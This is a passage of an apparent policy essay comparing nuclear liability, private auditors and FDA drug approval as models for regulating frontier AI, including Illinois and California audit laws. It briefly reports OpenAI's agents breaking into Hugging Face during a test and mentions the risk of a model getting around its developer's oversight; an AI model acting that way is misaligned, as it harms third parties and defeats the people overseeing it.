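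The reactor's owner takes on all liability to the public, so victims don't have to work out whether the owner or a parts supplier was at fault. After a severe release of radiation, the owner also gives up most of its legal defences. The industry therefore accepts something close to strict liability in return for the cap.

The largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and some families returned the money they hadn't spent. They also replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families and settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. The NRC reports that claims and legal costs came to about $71 million in total, roughly half of the primary cover then available. No US accident has drawn on the second layer.

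This is good evidence that the system pays promptly after a modest accident, but weak evidence of how it would handle a catastrophe. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 involved three reactors and has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, while the limit for a similar US accident would be $47.8 billion. Owners would also pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, so victims could wait nearly seven years for the full amount. Critics call the cap a subsidy because it lets reactor owners ignore part of the harm they might cause. Supporters answer that victims who relied on ordinary lawsuits might be paid later or not at all. Both may be right. A bankrupt utility would pay victims even less than one whose liability is capped, but the cap still leads owners to spend less on safety than they would if they expected to pay for all the damage.

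Accidents also cost owners money apart from lawsuits. After Three Mile Island, insurers paid the plant's operator $300 million for damage to its own property, according to ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents*, more than four times what they spent on the public's claims. A utility loses its reactor in a meltdown, whereas OpenAI still had its models after they broke into Hugging Face.

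### Why the nuclear industry began inspecting itself

Owners share the second layer equally, so a careless utility pays no more per reactor than a careful one. This does little to discourage carelessness, but it gives every other owner a reason to watch the careless utility, because the owner of ten reactors could owe about $1.66 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

Owners acted on this only after Three Mile Island. In 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the recommendation of a panel appointed by President Carter (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010). Jack Devanney, a blogger and fierce critic of the NRC, thinks the accident made owners realise that Price-Anderson had turned them into one another's insurers. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* gives a broader motive, that the industry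 recognised every utility suffers from the actions of any one. A second meltdown could have turned the public and Congress against all reactors, and no insurance policy would have covered the owners' losses from that.

INPO's inspectors work for the industry, and many have run plants. According to INPO's own account in the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, it visits each plant about every two years. The largest reviews have historically used 18 to 25 experts, who examine maintenance, training and management and watch operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO scores each plant from 1 to 5 and presents the results to the utility's chief executive. Between visits, staff monitor each plant's data for early signs of decline, and INPO intervenes more often at plants where they find them.

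Claims Journal reports that plants went from running about 60 per cent of the time to more than 90 per cent. INPO deserves only part of the credit, since the NRC also tightened its rules and owners had financial reasons to improve. The increase helps to explain why utilities tolerated the inspections. A well-maintained reactor breaks down less often and sells more electricity, so much of what INPO recommended also made money. Safety and profit align less well for AI developers, because making a model safe usually delays its sale.

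Insurers strengthened INPO's position. Membership is voluntary in theory, but Devanney says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. This arrangement fits Shavell's model. An insurer needs to know how careful its customer is, and INPO employs people who can judge this. The public benefits less because INPO's board decides who may see a plant's evaluation.

The state backed all this with its power to close a plant. In *Hostages of Each Other*, a history of INPO, Joseph Rees (1994) describes how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept in the control room. INPO then sent the company a damning assessment of its management, and its top executives soon left, so peer pressure worked only after the regulator had stopped the plant from earning money.

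After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* lists the difficulties. INPO dealt with 26 utilities and 66 sites, whereas drilling involved many more companies and kinds of equipment. Oil companies also had trade secrets to protect, and cooperation between them raised antitrust concerns that regulated utilities largely avoided. Even the industry outlet World Nuclear News, in *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, presents self-policing as a supplement to strong government regulation.

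Frontier AI falls somewhere between the two industries. It has even fewer companies than nuclear power, and an accident at one could bring new restrictions on all of them. But those companies compete for the same customers and guard the designs that inspectors would most need to see. They also don't have to pay for one another's accidents.

### Did licensing make reactors too expensive?

Price-Anderson leaves the NRC to decide whether a reactor may exist, by licensing its construction and operation. Supporters of nuclear power have long complained that the agency wrongly refuses too many reactors, or delays them so long that the effect is the same. If a utility burns coal instead, the smoke harms people too, but nobody holds the NRC responsible for that.

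The American Action Forum, a right-leaning think tank, counts only two nuclear plants approved under the previous licensing framework since 1989, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026). But the NRC also licensed several projects that utilities never built, including Fermi 3 in Michigan, so getting a licence was evidently not the only obstacle. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) traced most of the rise in US construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. Safety rules add to such expenses, but so does poor management, and the two are hard to separate.

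President Trump has taken the critics' side. In May 2025 he ordered the NRC to overhaul its rules by the end of 2026 and set a goal of quadrupling US nuclear capacity by 2050. The agency has since begun several dozen rule changes (Martucci, 2026, *A 'wholesale revision' of US nuclear rules is on the table*). A new licensing route, known as Part 53, lets designers propose their own ways of showing that a reactor meets safety goals, whereas older rules often prescribe the method. It also drops an explicit requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (Campbell, 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*), which critics regard as an open-ended demand to keep spending on ever smaller risks.

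Another change lets applicants reuse test data from military and Energy Department reactors. Supporters called the traditional route slow and expensive. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared the change would weaken independent review, partly because some of the data could be classified. The NRC says it will still judge every application itself, but it has been losing staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that those who left were "the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

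The new rules have produced too few reactors to show who is right. The liability cap is some reason for caution about loosening licensing, though. Owners don't expect to pay for the worst accidents, so licensing has to enforce much of the care that they would otherwise take to avoid liability. Congress extended Price-Anderson to 2065, so the threat of lawsuits would not grow to make up for looser licensing.

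### Applying the tests to AI

Liability suits frontier AI poorly on at least two of Shavell's tests. Victims may struggle to find the culprit, since even OpenAI did not at first recognise its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. Someone harmed by an altered copy of an open-weight model might never find out who ran it. Liability also has little advantage in administrative cost, because a regulator would have only a few companies to inspect. The best argument for liability is that developers know more about their own models than anyone else does.

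A high valuation does not guarantee that an AI company could pay for a disaster. An opinion article in Common Dreams cites reports that Anthropic plans to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, well above the $400 billion that would make the precaution in the earlier example worthwhile. But a valuation reflects what investors expect a company to earn, and they would expect much less from one whose model had just done $1 trillion of damage. Anthropic has also reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over a decade, about 80 per cent of it non-cancellable, so its suppliers could compete with the victims for whatever was left.

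In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes three changes to address these weaknesses: strict liability for the dangerous acts of advanced AI, punitive damages for accidents that could easily have been much worse, and compulsory insurance. Congress is also considering a liability clause in the SAFE AI Act.

Under strict liability, victims wouldn't have to show what a careful developer would have done, which matters because experts don't yet agree on how to make a powerful model safe. Hugging Face would have to show only that OpenAI's agents caused its losses, not that the staff on call had been careless. One objection is that developers capture only part of the benefit of their models, so if they had to pay for all the harm, they might hold back systems that would do more good than harm. Another is that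 a small developer, or one that gives its model away, might be ruined by liability for a stranger's misuse. Legislators could limit the rule to the most capable models and to harm that the developer could have foreseen, but a company still couldn't pay more than it has.

Weil's answer to that limit is punitive damages, which make a company pay, while it is still solvent, for the disaster it risked. Suppose the $2 billion precaution also cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 20 per cent to 10 per cent. The company already gains $0.25 billion from the lower risk of disaster, so it needs another $1.75 billion to break even. If it expects to pay $17.5 billion for the smaller accident, cutting that accident's risk by 10 percentage points is worth $1.75 billion. A company with $50 billion could pay those damages.

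The method depends on frequent warnings. If the precaution cut the chance of the smaller accident only from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the award would have to be $175 billion, and the company would be judgment-proof again. Even $17.5 billion is 175 times the harm in this example, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. A developer expecting a huge penalty for a near miss would have a strong reason to hide it, so others might not get the warning.

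### What insurers will cover

Compulsory insurance needs insurers willing to sell it, but many have moved towards excluding AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the US industry, offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026.

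Some specialist firms see an opportunity in insuring AI. In 2025 Armilla, working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began to cover companies whose AI tools perform worse than expected, such as a chatbot that gives customers false information. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded in the same period, combines insurance with audits of AI agents, much as nuclear insurers rely on INPO. These policies cover ordinary business losses. The Financial Times also reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of its sources put the amount much lower. Even $300 million is less than the $500 million of cover that a single nuclear site must carry.

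Insurers can handle a large loss at one customer if the others are unharmed, but a flaw in a widely used AI model could harm thousands of customers on the same day. Insurers also have little loss history from which to calculate premiums. Ordinary US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents too, but the Price-Anderson Act requires separate coverage for them. If a policy excludes AI, the victim may have only a claim against the company.

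Congress could create a similar pool for AI. If six developers had to raise $16 billion after an accident, each would owe about $2.7 billion and would want to know what the others were doing. This might give them the shared exposure that made INPO work. Rivals would also have to open their laboratories to one another's inspectors, which would probably require an antitrust exemption. Developers outside the United States might never pay in. Common Dreams proposes insurance and compensation funds "scaled to plausible harms", but no six companies could put enough into such a fund to cover the worst cases.

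### Harm that nobody can compensate

Insurance, compensation funds and lawsuits work only if someone is alive to receive the money. If an AI system killed everyone, there would be no claimant and no court, so the developer would never have to pay. Its owners and staff have a strong reason to avoid this outcome, since they would die too, but they would bear only a tiny share of the total loss. A developer may accept a small risk of extinction because it expects great profits, or because it believes a less careful rival would otherwise build the system first.

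For this reason, Common Dreams argues that only rules applied in advance can work: licences, independent tests, and the authority to halt dangerous work. It also calls for Congress to make executives personally liable, under civil and criminal law, if they certify a model as safe without due care or override safety findings. Shavell's 1986 paper likewise suggests that the threat of prison can deter people who have too little money to fear a lawsuit. But nobody can prosecute executives after an extinction. The law would have to punish careless certification even if the model did no harm, and a public authority would have to require the certificate and check it while the model could still be stopped.

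## Private auditors under state law: California, Illinois and the record of paid inspectors

Instead of carrying out safety checks itself, a public authority can require companies to hire private inspectors, as governments do for company accounts and many medical devices. In 2026 Illinois and California passed laws on private AI auditors. Both laws are cautious versions of an older proposal, in which private inspectors would also work out most of the detailed rules.

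### How a regulatory market would work

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed what they call a regulatory market in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Their proposal has four steps.

1. The government sets an outcome that developers must achieve. It might decide, for example, that no more than one in 10,000 attempts to get bomb-making instructions out of a model may succeed.
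2. It licenses several private regulators, which may be businesses or non-profits, if they can show that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. It obliges every developer to buy oversight from one of them. The private regulator can then impose requirements on its client and, if the government authorises it, collect fines.
4. It supervises the private regulators and withdraws the licence of any that fails.

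A private regulator could pay engineers close to what AI companies pay, and could change its tests within weeks, whereas a legislature might need years. Competition should also improve regulators' methods. If one regulator relies on teams of human testers and another achieves the same safety with cheaper monitoring software, developers will move to the second.

Developers may move to whichever regulator is least demanding. Clark and Hadfield answer that private regulators wouldn't compete on how well they protect the public, since each must achieve the government's required outcome to keep its licence. This works if officials can observe the outcome. They could count successful attempts to extract bomb-making instructions, but they can't measure the risk of a rare disaster by counting past ones. Suppose one regulator's clients run a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year and another's run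 a 0.1 per cent risk. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is about 95 per cent for the first group and 99.5 per cent for the second, so the government would learn very little from a clean record about which regulator to keep.

The threat of losing a licence is also a weaker deterrent when an auditor has few clients. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from each of five developers, and a developer that gets a bad report takes its business elsewhere. An auditor that reports a failure keeps $8 million. If it hides the failure, it keeps $10 million, or nothing if the government finds out and withdraws its licence. Honesty pays better only if the chance of being found out is above 20 per cent. With two clients the chance must be above 50 per cent, and with one client even near-certain detection doesn't make honesty pay better. There are so few frontier developers that some auditors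 will probably have only one or two clients.

The government could pay private regulators itself, but it would have to choose the terms carefully. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models a regulatory market with game theory, warns against paying them only when they catch a developer behaving unsafely. If the regulators are good at this, developers behave, the payments stop, and the regulators have no reason to keep improving their tests. The paper recommends paying them unless the government discovers that they missed something they should have caught. The government would then need people who can recognise a bad inspection, which takes some of the expertise that the private market was supposed to supply.

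### Illinois: compulsory audits from 2028

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

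From 1 January 2028 each of these companies must publish a safety framework. It must cover much the same topics as the developers' voluntary safety policies, as well as incidents and the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must also hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied. The auditor therefore compares the company's conduct mainly with a document that the company wrote, so a company that sets a lax threshold and keeps to it passes.

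This kind of audit could still be useful. Before the Hugging Face breach, for example, an auditor could have asked who at OpenAI had the authority to stop a test and whether those people would understand the alarms they received. But an auditor who visits once a year is unlikely to be there when a test goes wrong, and couldn't halt it even if they were.

In Illinois, developers choose their own auditors, whom the state does not accredit. An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts on frontier model safety. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first, because ordinary auditors may know too little about AI, while AI safety researchers may never have conducted a formal audit. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest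 in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on its findings.

The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and forbid copies or notes. The act doesn't expressly entitle the auditor to run tests on the model. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. If those officials ask for the report itself, the developer can still redact it, so the state may know less about the company than the auditor does.

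Under the act, auditors cannot stop a release, and the state cannot stop one because of a bad report. The attorney general can sue a company that skips its audit or breaks its own framework, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, those maximums are 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue. A thorough audit could well cost more than the lower fine. A good report doesn't protect the developer from lawsuits under other laws, and the act gives victims no new right to sue.

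Late amendments to the Illinois bill clarified who may act as an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect confidential information, partly in response to concerns from Anthropic, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Legislators also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028. It was reasonable to ask companies how outsiders could safely handle their secrets, but doing so let a company help write the rules for its own inspector.

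### California: accredited auditors whom nobody has to hire

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by January 2028 how it will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must consider whether an applicant has qualified staff and can manage conflicts of interest, and must set up procedures for suspending or removing organisations that fall short. The auditors may charge market rates to the companies they assess, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

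This resembles the licensing step of a regulatory market, but a regulatory market also obliges developers to buy the licensed services. In California, no developer has to hire a verifier or undergo an audit to build or sell a model. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's sponsor, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

Earlier drafts offered developers more legal protection in return for volunteering. The March 2025 version would have given them immunity from civil lawsuits over harm done by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). A later draft, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), replaced immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut. Under the law as passed, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but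 not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

Each change reduced the reward for getting certified, but also the damage a careless certifier could do. With full immunity, the developers most likely to lose in court would have gained most from finding a lenient certifier, and their victims would have lost the right to compensation. Now an audit helps a developer only if a jury, an insurer or a customer gives it weight. The auditor clause in the White House accord may create some demand for Californian verifiers, since a company could hire one to comply.

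The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. It applies to any audit of an AI system that checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. From 2029, anyone who conducts or sells such an audit must join a public registry. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not check systems it helped to build, or have any relationship with the client that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Its staff may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft also barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit, but legislators dropped this rule. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead.

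Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove the auditor. AB 1405 gives auditors no right of access to the client's systems, although the audit report must disclose any gaps in the evidence. The report goes to the client and need not be published. As in Illinois, an auditor who concludes that a model is dangerous can't stop its release.

### The Gujarat experiment

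Under all of these laws, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Auditors in Gujarat, India, once worked on the same terms, and an experiment there measured how much the arrangement distorted their reports.

Gujarat required many polluting factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator could impose severe penalties, including closing a factory. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with that regulator on a two-year trial involving 473 factories. They left about half under the existing system and changed several things at once for the others:

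- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- **Payment.** Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly.
- **Back-checks.** Independent engineers returned to a random sample of factories and measured the same pollutants again.
- **Bonuses.** In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to those of the back-checks.

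The researchers also arranged back-checks at factories under the old system to find out how honest its auditors were. Those auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Many of the reported readings fell just under the legal limit, which is hard to explain as honest error.

Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some firms audited factories in both groups and reported more honestly in the reformed one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character. The factories also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate amount relative to the differences between factories. Much of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once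 it received accurate reports.

This evidence is unusually strong because the factories were assigned to the new system at random. It does not show which change had the most effect, since the same factories received all of them. Nor does it show that more inspection always helps. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four economists, reports that doubling government inspections in Gujarat, with the extra visits assigned at random, improved compliance only slightly. Officials who used their own judgement were better at finding the worst offenders.

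The reform would be harder to copy for AI audits. An engineer can measure the soot from a smokestack again a few weeks later and expect a similar number, but two competent teams may test a model differently and disagree about what counts as dangerous. Random assignment also needs a pool of auditors who are all fit for the work, and Latham & Watkins doubt that frontier AI has one. Letting developers choose their auditors is still no safer, and may be riskier, because an auditor who wants to please a client has more room to do so when the result is a matter of judgement.

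### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Before the financial crisis of 2008, their business was close to a regulatory market. The US government officially recognised certain agencies, and its rules for banks and other investors relied on their ratings, which guaranteed demand. The companies that issued the debt chose and paid the agencies.

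The agencies gave their top rating, triple-A, to huge numbers of securities built from risky home loans. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. An issuer could approach several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating, so a strict agency risked losing the fee.

Conflict of interest was only one cause. The agencies' models relied on data from years of rising house prices and underestimated how many borrowers could default at once, and many investors who had no fees at stake made the same mistake. A change in the 1970s helps to isolate the effect of payment. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, but Standard & Poor's (S&P) began charging them for corporate bond ratings in 1974. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford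 and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower on average while only Moody's charged issuers, but rose to match Moody's once S&P charged them too.

The government could have withdrawn its recognition of the three largest rating agencies after the financial crisis, but it didn't. S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle lawsuits in 2015, and Moody's about $864 million in 2017, long after investors had lost their money. Regulators would have found it hard to exclude firms that so much of the financial system relied on. A state with only two or three competent AI auditors might hesitate to exclude one for the same reason.

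### The PIP breast implants

The European Union leaves much of the checking of medical devices to private firms called notified bodies. National governments approve these firms, and each manufacturer chooses and pays its own. From 1997, the German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the breast implants of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone that nobody had approved for medical use. Several hundred thousand women worldwide received PIP implants.

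TÜV's inspectors visited repeatedly but did not discover the fraud. They announced their visits in advance, and PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted that his staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. In March 2010 officials from the French medical devices agency, alerted by an unusual number of ruptures, inspected the factory and found the industrial silicone. A French court later sent Mas to prison for fraud.

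TÜV argued that PIP had deceived it, and that its job was to check the company's design documents and quality system, not the implants themselves. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice largely accepted this reading of the rules. It held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although it had to act if it saw signs that a device might not comply. The EU has since required unannounced inspections at least once every five years.

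It is harder to blame payment for the failure in the PIP case than for the credit ratings, since an auditor with no financial conflict could also have missed hidden evidence. The inspectors checked documents at times their client knew in advance, so a dishonest client could prepare. An Illinois auditor would have a similar problem when checking whether a developer follows its own framework, if the auditor relies on papers the developer provides on its own premises.

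### Which design rules do the new laws follow?

The evidence from Gujarat and from bond ratings supports having someone other than the client choose and pay the auditor. The Gujarat results also suggest that someone should repeat part of the auditor's work and that the findings should go to an authority able to punish the client. PIP's fraud shows that auditors need to test the product itself, sometimes without warning.

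Accounting also has a rule about auditors doing other business with their clients. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the following year.

| Design rule | Illinois (SB 315) | California (SB 813 and AB 1405) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the developer picks the auditor | No | No, though the state decides who may audit |
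| A common pool pays the auditor | No, but pay can't depend on findings | No; SB 813 has a similar ban on pay tied to results |
| Someone repeats a sample of the auditor's work | No | No, but the state can investigate complaints |
| The auditor tests the product, sometimes unannounced | Not required | Not required |
| The auditor has no other significant business with the developer | Partly: bans financial interests | Partly: bans relationships likely to impair independence |
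| An authority that can punish the developer gets the findings | Yes, in redacted form | No general duty to send it the report |

The laws are strongest on obvious conflicts of interest, but neither state has adopted the changes that improved reporting in Gujarat. Banning payment by results is sensible, but a developer can still hire a more lenient auditor the next year. Even the rules on auditors' other business are unclear. Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, also helps its own corporate clients adopt Claude. A lawyer could dispute whether that gives it a "financial interest" in Anthropic under the Illinois act, while California's broader wording seems more likely to cover it.

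Illinois could copy much of the Gujarat system by amending its existing act, which already charges large developers a share of the state's costs of administering it. Legislators could add the auditors' fees to that charge, let the emergency management agency assign the auditors, and pay a second team to repeat some of their work. The second team would raise the chance of catching a false report, the weak point in the example of the auditor with few clients.

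Requiring an auditor's signature before a developer could release a model would be a much larger step, because the auditor would in effect be issuing a licence. A developer with billions of dollars at stake would have far more reason to look for a lenient auditor, so the state would first need to take the choice of auditor away from developers. Some bills before Congress also rely on independent verifiers, and aviation regulators have gone further by letting manufacturers' own employees do some of the checking.

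### Can anyone audit without settled standards?

AI auditors lack the kind of detailed, profession-wide rules that accountants use to check a company's books. Laura Bennett, who spoke for the California Chamber of Commerce at a legislative hearing, called AB 1405 "premature" for this reason. According to Citizen Portal, she warned that a registry without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits and "breed distrust".

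The wording of the new laws supports her description of the field. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Illinois requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from accounting that does not specify how to measure whether a model can hack a hospital. A mid-2026 draft of SB 813 would have had a state commission write minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law instead requires the agency to consider existing standards and to convene working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

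At the same hearing Rob Ellerveld, who runs the Transparency Coalition, answered that business would not work without audited accounts and that AI needs similar public confidence. The history of accounting supports his side better than the analogy alone. In 1933, before the profession had formal auditing standards, Congress began requiring audited accounts from companies that sold shares to the public. Five years later it emerged that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented roughly $20 million of its assets, including stock in warehouses that did not exist. Its auditors had never inspected the stock, because custom then didn't require it. In 1939 the profession began requiring auditors to watch stock being counted and to confirm debts with the debtors.

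A duty to audit can come before good standards and help to produce them. But accountants improved their standards only after a large fraud, and a serious AI accident could do more harm than false accounts. An auditor can already establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, who saw the results, and whether anyone had the authority to act on an alarm. It is much harder to tell whether the tests would detect a dangerous model, and a signed report could give the public more confidence than the science justifies. California addresses this by making auditors list anything within the audit's scope that they did not assess. Illinois requires a description of the method and of the information reviewed, but no such list.

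## State approval before sale: the case of medicines

Auditors in California and Illinois can criticise an AI model but can't keep it off the market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medicine off the market. No company may sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA has judged the evidence on it, which the company must supply. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, said AI companies should have to convince a regulator in the same way. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* quotes him as saying, "That seems like the very least we should have for AI." The FDA has worked roughly like this since 1962, so economists and doctors have had time to count its mistakes.

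### How a medicine reaches the market

A company first studies a new compound in the laboratory and in animals, then asks the FDA for permission to test it on people. An ethics board at the hospital or university must also approve the study, and participants normally sign a form explaining the risks, according to Kendall Hunt's *The Prescription Drug Approval Process*.

| Step | What happens | Who has to make the case |
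|---|---|---|
| Permission for trials | The company submits its early data and a trial plan, and may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects | The company supplies the data, but the FDA must find a reason to say no |
| Phase 1 | A few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can find a tolerable dose | The company, though the FDA can halt the trial |
| Phase 2 | Researchers look for early signs that the drug works in patients | The company, as in phase 1 |
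| Phase 3 | Researchers compare the drug with a placebo or the usual treatment in a much larger group | The company, which must show that the drug works |
| Review | FDA staff examine the results and decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks | The company, since it may not sell the drug without approval |
| After approval | The company and the FDA watch for new side effects | The FDA, which must produce evidence of a problem before it can withdraw approval |

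Phase 2 usually enrols 100 to 300 patients and phase 3 enrols 1,000 to 3,000 or more, according to the law firm Daeryun Law. The company pays for these trials and scientists outside the FDA run them, but the agency can inspect the trial sites and reanalyse the data. The FDA's own review is fairly short, and it aims to decide on standard drugs within ten months and priority drugs within six. "It's the clinical trials that take so long," said Sandra Kweder, then deputy director of its Office of New Drugs.

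### How thalidomide changed the law

Before 1962 a company had to show the FDA only that a drug was safe. It could start selling the drug 60 days after filing its application if the agency did not object, according to American Nurse's *FDA marks 50 years of Kefauver-Harris amendment*. The FDA could extend that period to 180 days. Companies also routinely sent doctors new drugs to try on patients.

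In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, received an application for Kevadon, a sedative better known as thalidomide. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*. The manufacturer repeatedly sent what it regarded as proof of safety, but Kelsey kept asking for better evidence. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide caused more than 10,000 such defects worldwide, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. No company marketed it in the United States, but about 20,000 Americans took it in unregulated trials.

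Kelsey had stopped thalidomide under the old law, so the case did not obviously call for a new one. But Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on expensive drugs that did little, and the scandal gave his bill the support it had lacked. Although the scandal was about safety, the resulting law was largely about efficacy. The FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* explains that the amendments required "substantial evidence" that a drug works. The amendments also gave the FDA control over human trials and ended the rule that let a company sell a drug if the agency had not responded by a deadline.

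### What did the 1962 law cost?

The best-known estimate comes from the economist Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman built a statistical model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model tracked the rises and falls before 1962 well and predicted about 41 new drugs a year afterwards, so he attributed the whole drop to the 1962 law.

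He then estimated the value of the missing drugs by their consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they actually pay. Patients lost $300 million to $400 million a year, plus about $50 million because established drugs faced less competition. But they also saved at most $100 million to $150 million a year by buying fewer ineffective drugs. Peltzman thought the true saving was less than half of that, since doctors stop prescribing drugs that don't work. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on the $5 billion that Americans spent on medicines each year.

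Peltzman concludes that the drugs kept out by the efficacy rule were not mostly useless, and that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have done about as well. His own figures leave some room for doubt. By his deliberately harsh reading of the American Medical Association's evaluations, 16 of 80 drugs from just before the law were ineffective or poor value, compared with 9 of 94 from after it. He treated the difference as inconclusive because chance alone would produce one that large about 7 per cent of the time.

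Economists and health officials soon disputed such estimates. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on Peltzman's article in the same journal, and a 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive describes the policy community's reception of such studies as "exceedingly chilly". The model can't separate the effect of the law from that of the thalidomide scandal, which would have made companies and doctors more cautious anyway. It also implies that the number of new drugs in the United States fell by 66 per cent, but the number fell by only 54 per cent relative to Britain, which regulated drugs more lightly at the time. Peltzman replies that the comparison with Britain understates the damage, because a company that couldn't sell a drug in America might not develop it at all.

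The FDA's review of drugs from before 1962 suggests that patients had been wasting more money on ineffective drugs than Peltzman estimated. By 1984 the agency had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Many patients would have taken these as combinations of older ingredients, which Peltzman left out of his estimate. He also left safety to a separate study, where he concluded that the law looked worse when he counted unusually harmful and unusually useful drugs. The law probably reduced the number of new drugs considerably, but its net effect on patients is much less certain.

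### Faster reviews and the drugs approved at the deadline

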